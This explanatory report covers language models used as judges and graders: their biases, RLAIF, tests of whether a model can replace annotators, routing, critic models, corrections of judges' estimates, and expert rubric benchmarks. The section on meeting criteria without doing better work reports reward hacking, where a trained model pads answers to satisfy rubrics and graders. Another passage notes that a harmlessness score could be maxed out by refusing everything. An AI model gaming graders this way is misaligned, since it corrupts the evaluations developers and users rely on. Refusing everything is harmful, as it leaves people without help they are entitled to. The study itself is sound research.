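These figures don't show that GPT-4 judged better than a person, because it could score well by giving the typical answer more reliably than any one person does, as the AI verifiers for masks could. The six models also differed widely in quality, from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. Agreement between GPT-4 and people ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. A developer comparing two versions of the same chatbot should expect agreement closer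 to 70%.

When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgement. The people found the judgement reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have pointed out errors they had missed. But most of Wu's participants didn't notice when a page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, so being willing to change a choice after seeing GPT-4's judgement is weak evidence that GPT-4 was right.

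### Position, output format, length and self-preference

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of similar answers and had three models judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because even people couldn't tell some of the pairs apart.

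The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of model calls and turns inconsistent verdicts into ties. Choosing the order at random needs only one call per comparison, and the bias balances out over thousands of items, but many individual labels are still wrong.

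The order of the answers still affects newer models' judgements. When Jha swapped the answers in MultiPref, the winner changed on 44.6% of items for one Qwen model, 24.5% for another and 23.7% for Google's Gemma 4. Jha calls a single-order judgement on this task close to a coin flip. That is fair for the first model, since a judge choosing at random would change its answer half the time, but it overstates the problem for the other two.

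The output format can matter even more. Jha changed one judge's required output from a JSON object to a single digit, keeping the prompt and settings the same. The two sets of verdicts matched on only 47.2% of 500 items. The verdict moved from answer A to answer B on 146 items and from B to A on only 3. A developer who changes the output format halfway through a project could therefore mistake the resulting shift in verdicts for a change in the chatbot.

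Judges can also favor padded answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

GPT-4 did worse at marking mathematics. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 tests, including on problems it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was judging misled it. Asking it to work through the problem first reduced the failures to 6. Having it write a solution separately and then use that as a reference reduced them to 3. Writing an answer first wasn't enough on harder material. GPT-4o, prompted to do this, scored only 56.57% overall on *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for model judges. Current models reason much better, so that score is out of date, but they may still misjudge answers to problems they can't solve, because they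 have little to go on except how the answers look.

The evidence on whether judges prefer their own answers is less clear. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. They concluded that they had too little data to decide whether the models showed self-preference. A controlled test is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality. The two judges in *VIF-Bench* showed no sign of self-preference, but that is too few to be strong evidence.

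A judge's measured accuracy also depends on which people it is compared with. All three of Jha's judges agreed more often with MultiPref's crowdworkers than with its experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Developers may have trained the models on crowdworkers' preferences, though Jha could not check this.

### The model labels everything

The simplest way to use a model judge is to have it label all the training data. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* had already used AI feedback, but did not test it against human labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran that test at Google:

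1. A large model, PaLM 2 L, reads a prompt and two answers and explains which is better.
2. The researchers record how likely it is to write "1" or "2" next, for example 60% and 40%.
3. They swap the answers, repeat the process and average the results.
4. They train a reward model on these probabilities, then use it to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2.

For comparison, they trained the same small model with human labels, and people evaluated the results:

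| | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful responses preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Responses rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons on summaries and helpfulness, people liked models trained on a language model's labels about as much as models trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that the language model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Using both kinds of label together was no better than using human labels alone.

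The harmlessness result is less impressive than it looks because people rated only whether each response was harmful. A chatbot could score 100% by refusing every request or by giving the kind of stock answers that Anthropic's early chatbots gave.

PaLM 2 L matched human choices on 78.0% of summary pairs, which the researchers compare with the 73% to 77% agreement between people in Stiennon's project. But they tested PaLM 2 L only on pairs where the human annotator was confident, which are easier to judge. Its best agreement with human choices was 69.1% on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness.

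Less accurate labels made the trained model only slightly worse. When the smallest PaLM 2 labelled the summaries, its labels matched people's only 62.7% of the time, yet people preferred the resulting model to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the large labeller. This fits the earlier evidence that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. Systematic errors are more dangerous. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a judge's bias or overconfidence can distort what the trained model learns, and says that many systems keep some human supervision for this reason.

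Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model and having the small labeller score each new summary from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from the version with a reward model 60% of the time. Part of the advantage may be that the labeller, unlike a reward model, doesn't go out of date as the model being trained changes.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

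A developer can't infer from results on summaries whether a model can label something else, and 70% agreement could be good or bad depending on how often people agree with each other on the task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test with a yes-or-no result. It requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label 100 items. The test compares the model with Ana by counting how many of Ben's and Chloe's labels each of them matches on each item. The model might do better on 15 items and Ana on 12, and they might tie on the other 73. The model is then at least as good as Ana on 88% of items, and Ana is at least as good as the model on 85%.

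Because models are cheaper than human annotators, the test subtracts a margin from the person's figure before checking whether the model's figure is significantly higher. The model beats Ana with a margin of 10 percentage points (p = 0.007), but without the margin, its 3-point lead could easily be chance. The test repeats this comparison for Ben and Chloe, correcting for the number of comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, which here means at least two of the three.

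On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed. That figure overstates how often any particular model would pass, because the researchers tried six models and four ways of prompting them.

The test also requires the same people to label every item, which is unusual in crowdsourced work. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each.
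2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these labels.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the model's, and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat the process several hundred times. The model passes if alpha falls by less than a set margin in more than 95% of the rounds.

The margin is 10% of the human disagreement. If people reach an alpha of 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60 and the margin is 0.06, so alpha must stay above 0.34 when the model's labels are included.

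The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With standard prompts, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on CEBaB, a text dataset. No model passed on a text dataset about loneliness, where the human annotators had an alpha of 0.90 and including the best model's labels reduced it to 0.61. About 100 items were often enough to reach a decision.

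The test seems to identify the right models, at least where the answers are known. On one image dataset that has official labels as well as people's votes, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of those nine passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test means little when human annotators hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that labelled at random could pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. MultiPref meets that threshold with an alpha of 0.28, but five datasets of judgements about generated images, video and speech do not, with alphas from 0.01 to 0.12. A model can also pass by matching the majority's preferences and ignoring a minority's, so they suggest testing each group of annotators separately where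 that matters.

Both tests compare the model with one typical annotator, but many projects rely on a majority vote. A model that is right 82% of the time should pass against annotators who are each right 80% of the time. But replacing three of those annotators with the model would make the labels worse, because their majority vote was right 89.6% of the time in the earlier example. Asking the model three times would help little, because it would mostly repeat its mistakes.

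### The model routes hard items to people

A model that fails such a test may still label most of the items well. Routing means letting the model label those items and sending the rest to people. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), which introduced MultiPref, Miranda and colleagues proposed training a router to decide which comparisons go to the model and which go to people. Such a router depends on the individual labels it was trained on, so Jha expects the choice between experts and crowdworkers to affect it, but did not test this.

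A simpler method has several models label every item and sends people the items on which the models disagree. This works only if the models disagree about the items that need human review. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using texts from 14 political science studies. Each task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent. Thirteen models and the three researchers labelled 100 texts per study using the same instructions, and the researchers didn't discuss difficult cases.

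In the seven studies where people agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had alphas of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. In the other seven, people averaged 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them. Models also disagreed with each other far more on texts that divided the researchers. On a scale from 0 (all models agree) to 0.5 (an even split), their disagreement rose from 0.075 to 0.250 in the first group of studies and from 0.085 to 0.239 in the second.

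The researchers then recruited five specialists with doctorates to label texts from two of the studies. For each study, they chose the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least:

| Agreement between | Models agree most | Models agree least |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 93% | 60% |
| Two of the researchers | 93% | 60% |
| Two models | 99% | 57% |
| An expert and a model | 90% | 56% |
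| Two crowdworkers | 60% | 66% |

The models disagreed where experts did too, so their disagreement can help find hard items. A label from one expert is unreliable for these items, however, because the experts' 60% agreement is only 10 points above chance. If each text has a right answer and experts make independent errors, 60% agreement means that each expert is right about 72% of the time. A majority vote of three experts would then be right 81% of the time, and a majority vote of five 87%. A project that routes disputed items to people should therefore budget for several labels per item.

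If a text supports two readings, even five labels won't settle it, and the money is better spent on improving the instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one study, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement between people, measured by alpha, rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models improved to a similar level, though two small ones did worse with the longer instructions. For texts that remain ambiguous, the researchers suggest reporting a range. If 100 of 1,000 texts are ambiguous and 450 of the others are labelled "yes", the share of "yes" texts is between 45% and 55%.

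The size of the drop from 93% to 60% is uncertain because each figure is based on only 20 texts. The researchers also chose the extremes, so the difference would be smaller between ordinary easy and hard items. None of the tasks involved comparing chatbot answers.

Routing also misses the errors that all the models share. Even on the texts where models agreed most, an expert and a model gave different labels about 10% of the time. If a project accepted 800 such labels without review, an expert would disagree with about 80 of them. Not all of these would be model errors, because experts also disagreed with each other 7% of the time. Without review, the project can't tell how many are errors, so people should also check a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

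Other tasks show that disagreement between models isn't always a good guide for routing. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), people and five models could give each message several labels. The overlap between two annotators (the labels they shared divided by all the labels either used) averaged 0.30 for a model and a person and about 0.52 for two people. For pairs of models, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.68. The models therefore shared readings that people didn't, and a router based on disagreement between models would miss many of these cases.

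*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) describes the opposite problem. Models labelling descriptions of rituals agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.23, compared with 0.57 for two people. For synchronous singing, kappa was 0.92 between the people and about 0.27 between the models. A router that relied on agreement between models would have sent people many texts that they found easy, which wastes money but does less harm than missing errors.

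Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human labels on quality alone, which goes further than these results support. They acknowledge that trained annotators who discussed difficult cases would probably have agreed with each other more than the three researchers did.

### The model criticises and the person decides

A model can also help people with the hard items by pointing out possible errors before they decide. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them, so the researchers knew which errors CriticGPT should find. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the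 altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning.

CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, even though they had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. People preferred model-written critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time, but 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own errors.

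The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use. CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, which gave it an advantage in tests on inserted bugs. The test with natural errors gave people an advantage because it used only errors that a person had already caught, yet raters still preferred the model's critiques. The researchers add that some people could surely outperform current models, though the contractors in the study were typical of those who worked on ChatGPT.

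Critic models' main weakness is reporting bugs that don't exist, and longer critiques contain more of these. In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The resulting reviews caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented ones, and they were more thorough than reviews people wrote alone. People therefore contributed mainly by removing false alarms, which is useful if each one takes up an hour of a programmer's time.

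Critic models may also help check existing labels. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless", and most of those tasks didn't involve code. But its comments, like pre-labels for images, could draw people's attention away from errors it missed.

### People correct the model's average

Sometimes a developer only needs an average, such as how often a new chatbot beats an old one, and not a correct label for every item. A model judge can then label everything while people label a random sample, which is used to estimate and correct the error in the judge's average. This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) attributes it to a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos and colleagues, and *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls the correction a "rectifier".

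Suppose a judge gives the new chatbot a win rate of 62% on 10,000 items. On another 400 items, chosen at random from the same source, the judge gives it 61% and people give it 56%. The judge is therefore about 5 points too generous:

corrected win rate = 62% + (56% − 61%) = 57%

The judge's figure alone would have a 95% interval of about 61% to 63%, which looks precise but ignores the judge's bias. The corrected figure has a much wider interval. Its standard error has two parts, one from the judge's average on the 10,000 items and one from the difference between people and judge on the 400:

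standard error = √(variance of judge's labels / 10,000 + variance of (person − judge) / 400)

Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The variance of the judge's labels is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356. If the judge and people agree on 80% of items, the difference between their labels is 0 on those items and either 1 or −1 on the rest. Its average is −0.05, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975:

√(0.2356 / 10,000 + 0.1975 / 400) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

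With the 400 human labels alone, the standard error would be √(0.56 × 0.44 / 400), or 2.5 points. Adding the 10,000 judge labels reduces it by only about 0.2 points, as much as another 76 human labels would, and gives a 95% interval of about 52.5% to 61.5%. Even a million judge labels would hardly reduce the error further, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 items.

The developer can do better by trusting the judge less. The corrected win rate can also be written as the people's figure plus the change in the judge's figure between the two sets of items:

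corrected win rate = 56% + w × (62% − 61%)

With w = 1, this is the same 57%. With w = 0, it ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow people's, and for 80% agreement it is about 0.58, which gives 56.6%. The table shows the standard error in percentage points for different levels of agreement, keeping the other figures the same:

| Agreement between judge and people | w = 1 | Best w |
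|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| No judge (400 human labels only) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When the judge agrees with human annotators 70% of the time, about GPT-4's rate on closely matched models, applying the full correction from prediction-powered inference gives a worse estimate than using the human labels alone. At 90% agreement, adding the judge's labels improves the estimate more than adding 500 human labels would. Prediction-powered inference therefore saves the most money on tasks where the judge was already good, and elsewhere it mainly removes the judge's bias.

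The correction can only bring the estimate closer to what these particular annotators would have said. If they prefer longer answers, the corrected win rate will be biased towards longer answers. The 400 items must also be a random sample. A project that uses routing needs to draw this sample separately rather than reuse the human labels it already has for the hard items. Judges probably make more mistakes on those items, so a correction based on them would be too large for the easy ones, or even in the wrong direction.

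## Experts, rubrics and automated grading, 2024 to 2026

Adjusting a model judge to better match human labels only helps if the labellers can tell good work from bad. By 2024, general annotators often couldn't judge specialised work, so NVIDIA left coding prompts out of HelpSteer2. Developers therefore began paying doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals.

Reinforcement learning added to the demand. It had worked very well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the final answer, but most professional work has no single right answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend training for such work with rubrics, which are lists of criteria, usually weighted, for grading answers to a request. They see rubrics as a middle ground between automatic checks and preference comparisons, from which reward models tend to learn superficial features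 such as length.

Experts' answers became less valuable as models improved. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in September 2024 doctors could still improve models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, the newest models outscored doctors without this help. Experts now spend much of their time writing tasks and criteria instead of answers.

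### From an expert's task to a score

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes a tax task about Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. One agent correctly concluded that either date would satisfy this rule, but didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which she might need to know if the sale fell through.

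Experts build such tasks in several steps, which two other benchmarks describe:

1. An expert picks a piece of work, writes the request and prepares the files. For *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test of work with spreadsheets, experts started from work at which leading models had failed them.
2. The expert writes a reference answer and uses it to write the criteria, as in *GDP.pdf* (2026), a test of questions about professional documents.
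3. Other people review the task. *GDP.xlsx* had three rounds, covering the file, the request, the expected reasoning and the criteria.
4. A model grader reads each new answer and decides which criteria it meets.

Suppose that Anna's rubric has three criteria, and that an agent also makes an error about the size of the tax break:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that either date satisfies the residence rule | +8 | Yes |
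| Warns that she stops qualifying around the end of August 2027 | +6 | No |
| Claims that the whole gain is tax-free, however large | −4 | Yes |

HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, divides the points earned by the maximum possible:

score = (8 − 4) / (8 + 6) = 29%

Without the error, the score would be 57%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula, which gives points for avoiding an error and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. The same answer, with the error, scores 8/18, or 44%. A blank page scores 4/18, or 22%, because it makes no false claims. A buyer therefore can't compare percentages from two rubrics without knowing the formulas.

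In some tests, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. *DAYJOB* (2026), the paper on Surge AI's tests, uses this rule. *GDP.pdf* ranks models by it but also reports an average score. The rule suits work where one omission can have serious consequences, but it makes the result very sensitive to grading errors. If a grader wrongly rejects 3% of met criteria, a perfect answer to a task with 12 criteria will fail 31% of the time (1 − 0.97¹²).

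A program can sometimes check part of the work. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which agents work in a simulated patient record system. A program checks whether they changed the records correctly, and a rubric covers their reasoning and notes.

### HealthBench

OpenAI recruited 262 physicians for HealthBench, a benchmark released in 2025. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, and it uses GPT-4.1 as the grader.

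To test the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met certain criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In most cases two physicians judged the same reply on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They therefore agreed about 77% of the time, but because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, chance alone would produce 65% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36.

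HealthBench reports agreement as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so both labels count equally. Each F1 score combines precision (the share of the grader's uses of a label that match the physicians') with recall (the share of the physicians' uses that the grader matches). A grader that marked everything as met would match 77% of the physicians' judgements but have a macro-F1 of 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, agreeing with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample and got 0.707.

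The test covers only 34 general criteria, which many conversations share. When *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench to grade Google's AI summaries, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation. The grader may do better on these, since finding a particular fact is often easier than deciding whether a reply is suitably cautious, but the published figure doesn't show whether it does.

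Results from related datasets are mixed. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, compared its graders with HealthBench's physicians on 52 cases. The graders' agreement scores with the physicians were 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 between physicians. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, a GPT-5.1 grader's agreement score was 0.779 with one group of physicians and 0.738 with another, so differences of a few hundredths may depend on which physicians took part.

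Borgohain and Mariathas also found that only 2.4% of the variation in judgements came from some physicians being stricter than others, while 15.8% came from the criteria and 81.8% depended on the particular case. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a vendor would gain little by dropping them.

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. This finding is useful to task writers, who can add details such as a patient's age but can't settle open medical questions. But unclear cases explained only about 3% of the variation. Much of the rest may be ordinary inconsistency, and repeated judgements would be needed to distinguish it from real differences of opinion.

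Scores for individual answers are especially unreliable. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians' scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 1. An average over hundreds of cases is much steadier, unless one physician is consistently stricter.

### GDPval

GDPval, which OpenAI released later in 2025, covers 44 occupations, including nursing, law and industrial engineering. It evaluates mainly by comparison rather than with a rubric. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) required experts to have at least four years' experience, and those they recruited averaged 14. Candidates also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten applicants contributed tasks.

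These experts produced 1,320 tasks, each with a request and a finished piece of work, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Models screened the tasks for problems, and people reviewed each one five times on average. A generalist checked that the task met the rules, someone from the same occupation checked that it was realistic and possible to complete, and a third reviewer worked with the author on revisions.

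For the 220 public tasks, other experts compared models' work with the human expert's without being told which was which. They rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as at least as good as the human's. The test wasn't perfectly blind, because Grok's work sometimes included its name.

The comparisons covered anything that matters to a professional, including layout. GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting errors. When the researchers told it to check its files, black squares disappeared from its PDFs and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. It is fair to count the black squares because they would annoy a client, but a low win rate didn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 lacked professional knowledge.

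Patwardhan and colleagues found that pairs of experts agreed 70.8% of the time and that an automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, which they describe as only 5 percentage points lower. Ties earn half credit in these figures, so two graders choosing at random with the same probabilities would score at least 50%. The experts were therefore at most 20.8 points above chance and the grader at most 15.7, about three quarters as much. The grader, built on GPT-5, was also less reliable on strong OpenAI models, possibly because models favour their own answers. It frequently failed on 12 tasks for practical reasons, such as a lack of internet access.

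The main argument for automated grading is cost. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine expert comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model, and each took over an hour. The value they put on the tasks implies a wage of about $45 an hour, so grading one model would cost around $90,000 even if experts accepted their usual pay.

### A harder medical test

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, in April 2026. *MDIA* (2026) reports that it has 525 tasks, selected from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and chatbots. At least three physicians reviewed each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of teaching slides. The benchmark adjusts scores for length, so that a model can't raise its score simply by writing more.

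The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4, running in that product, scored 59.0, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. In about a third of the examples, doctors had tried to expose models' weaknesses, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their normal rate. This selection should lower models' scores more than doctors', which makes the result more impressive.

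However, the scoring probably favours models. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76.1% of the weight in the original HealthBench rewards an answer for including something. If the new rubrics are similar, a doctor who leaves out what a colleague already knows will lose points. Adjusting for length reduces the penalty for brevity but doesn't restore those points.

*MDIA* also found a fault in OpenAI's published testing code. The code passes on only the user's last message, although the user had sent more than one in 115 of the 525 cases. A team that ran it unchanged would be grading some answers written without the earlier messages. *MDIA* adds that a company selling medical models has a conflict of interest when it writes the test, and that such scores can't replace clinical trials. Both points seem right, particularly when the company's own product ranks first.

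### Rubrics as training rewards

Gunjal and colleagues, at Scale AI, used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, a larger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Qwen wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them against these criteria, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

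The researchers tried two ways of scoring responses with a rubric. One added up weighted criteria (1.0 for an essential one, 0.3 for an optional one). The other showed GPT-4o-mini the whole rubric and asked for one score from 1 to 10, which worked better. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on GPT-4o-mini's ratings without a rubric. A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training questions from HealthBench and 1,000 others for testing, shows where the gain came from:

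| What GPT-4o-mini used to score the answers | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well as those written by the model. Expert knowledge therefore still mattered, but a good answer could convey much of it to the model in place of a list of criteria.

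Models seem less able to replace experts at writing rubrics in finance. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports that its automatic method reproduced 40.7% to 80.8% of experts' criteria, including the correct value, across three benchmarks. Simpler methods often named the right topic but left out the figure. A criterion such as "states the company's revenue growth" is nearly useless if the grader doesn't know what the growth was. The experts' rubrics in one benchmark were also flawed, because they listed many facts that the question hadn't asked for.

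Experts also differ in how they write and apply rubrics. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with experts' scores, and only 40% came within 10 percentage points of them. The experts agreed with each other little better, partly because some wrote more detailed rubrics or gave more partial credit. Yet when the experts saw the automated grading, they called 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. As with GPT-4's judgements on MT-Bench, such approval is weak evidence that the grades were right.

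### Meeting the criteria without doing better work

A model trained on a rubric can raise its score without improving its answers if the grader gives credit for criteria the answers don't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, measured both problems.

To study grading errors, researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. After every 25 training steps, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. They counted the grader's decision as wrong if all three models disagreed with it.

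The share of wrong credits on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training when GPT-4o-mini was the grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The model trained with the weaker grader scored highest on HealthBench after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while its training reward kept rising.

Gunjal's team used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to grade them on HealthBench, so some of their reported gain may come from errors like these. They also found a relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. That gain can hardly come from misleading a grader, so part of the improvement is probably real.

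Graders wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally often. They accepted answers that met only half of a compound criterion, such as giving Anna's deadline without the reason for it. They credited points that the answer only implied. They also accepted related statements that were too general, such as advice to "think about timing". Writing separate criteria for the deadline and the reason would prevent the first error with little extra work.

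Even with better grading, training produced medical answers that did better under the rubric but worse without it. When the three leading models compared answers using the rubric, they chose those from the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

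The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list what an answer to Anna should contain, but they cannot list every irrelevant or false thing it might add. A model can therefore score well by mentioning everything that might be relevant, but longer answers contained more false claims.

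No people judged these answers, and doctors might have liked the longer ones more. But model judges have often favoured long answers, and here they preferred the shorter ones. The experiment used a small model and mostly automatically written rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once. The effect could be much larger or smaller for a leading model trained on experts' rubrics, though HealthBench's physician-written criteria lean the same way.

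Several teams have tried to reduce the problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair weak criteria before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the model can't keep adapting to the same list. Neither approach guarantees that a rubric penalises every important fault, so a developer should also have experts compare whole answers without the rubric, as GDPval does.

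### Combining comparisons with a rubric

Comparing two answers doesn't show whether either is good, and scoring answers against a short list of criteria gives many of them the same score. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods for search engines, where a model judges how relevant documents are to a query.

The judge first compares the documents for each query, and the researchers turn its preferences into Bradley-Terry scores. These scores have no common zero, so a score of 2 may mean an excellent document for one query and a poor one for another. The judge then applies five yes-or-no criteria to every document, from "is it on the right topic?" to "does it treat the topic in depth?". Finally, a statistical model from educational testing, called item response theory, shifts and stretches each query's scores to fit these answers:

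P(document meets criterion) = σ(γ × (τ × s + α − β))

Here s is the document's Bradley-Terry score, and α and τ shift and stretch the scores for its query. Each criterion has a difficulty β and a value γ for how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones, both the same for every query. In one test, the criterion for answering a question directly had a difficulty of 0.71, so a document with an adjusted score of 0.71 has a 50% chance of meeting it. The same document has about a 98% chance of being on topic and a 9% chance of treating the topic in depth.

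The researchers compared the results with 7,080 grades from 46 people with degrees in the relevant subjects. The adjustment raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The method never changes the order of documents within a query, so it can't correct a judge that scores the wrong document higher. It might help chatbot developers tell whether two answers are both good or both bad, but this study didn't test chatbots.

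### Errors in experts' answers

Expert tests can also contain wrong answers. The best-known case is Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,500 very difficult academic questions. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI tools for science, checked the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. It estimated that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of these questions.

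The exam's makers responded by having experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. They estimated the rate of disagreement at about 18% and announced a version they would keep revising. The two figures measure somewhat different things, since a paper can contradict a correct answer. Even if only 18% of the answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 82% on this set.

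The way the makers collected questions probably contributed to the errors. They accepted only questions that leading models had failed, which raises the share of wrong answers, as it did in ImageNet-Hard. Reviewers also didn't have to verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes. Any test that starts from models' failures, including *GDP.xlsx*, needs especially careful review.

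By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the original exam among its legacy tests and used one called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

### Vendors that sell training data and publish tests

Companies that supply experts for training models now also publish many of the tests used to evaluate models. Surge AI's website lists its benchmarks beside its training services and experts. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* rank models on tasks written by the company's experts and industry partners. *GDPx*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks made with 14 data companies. Data companies know many professionals and see where models fail, so they are well placed to write realistic tests.

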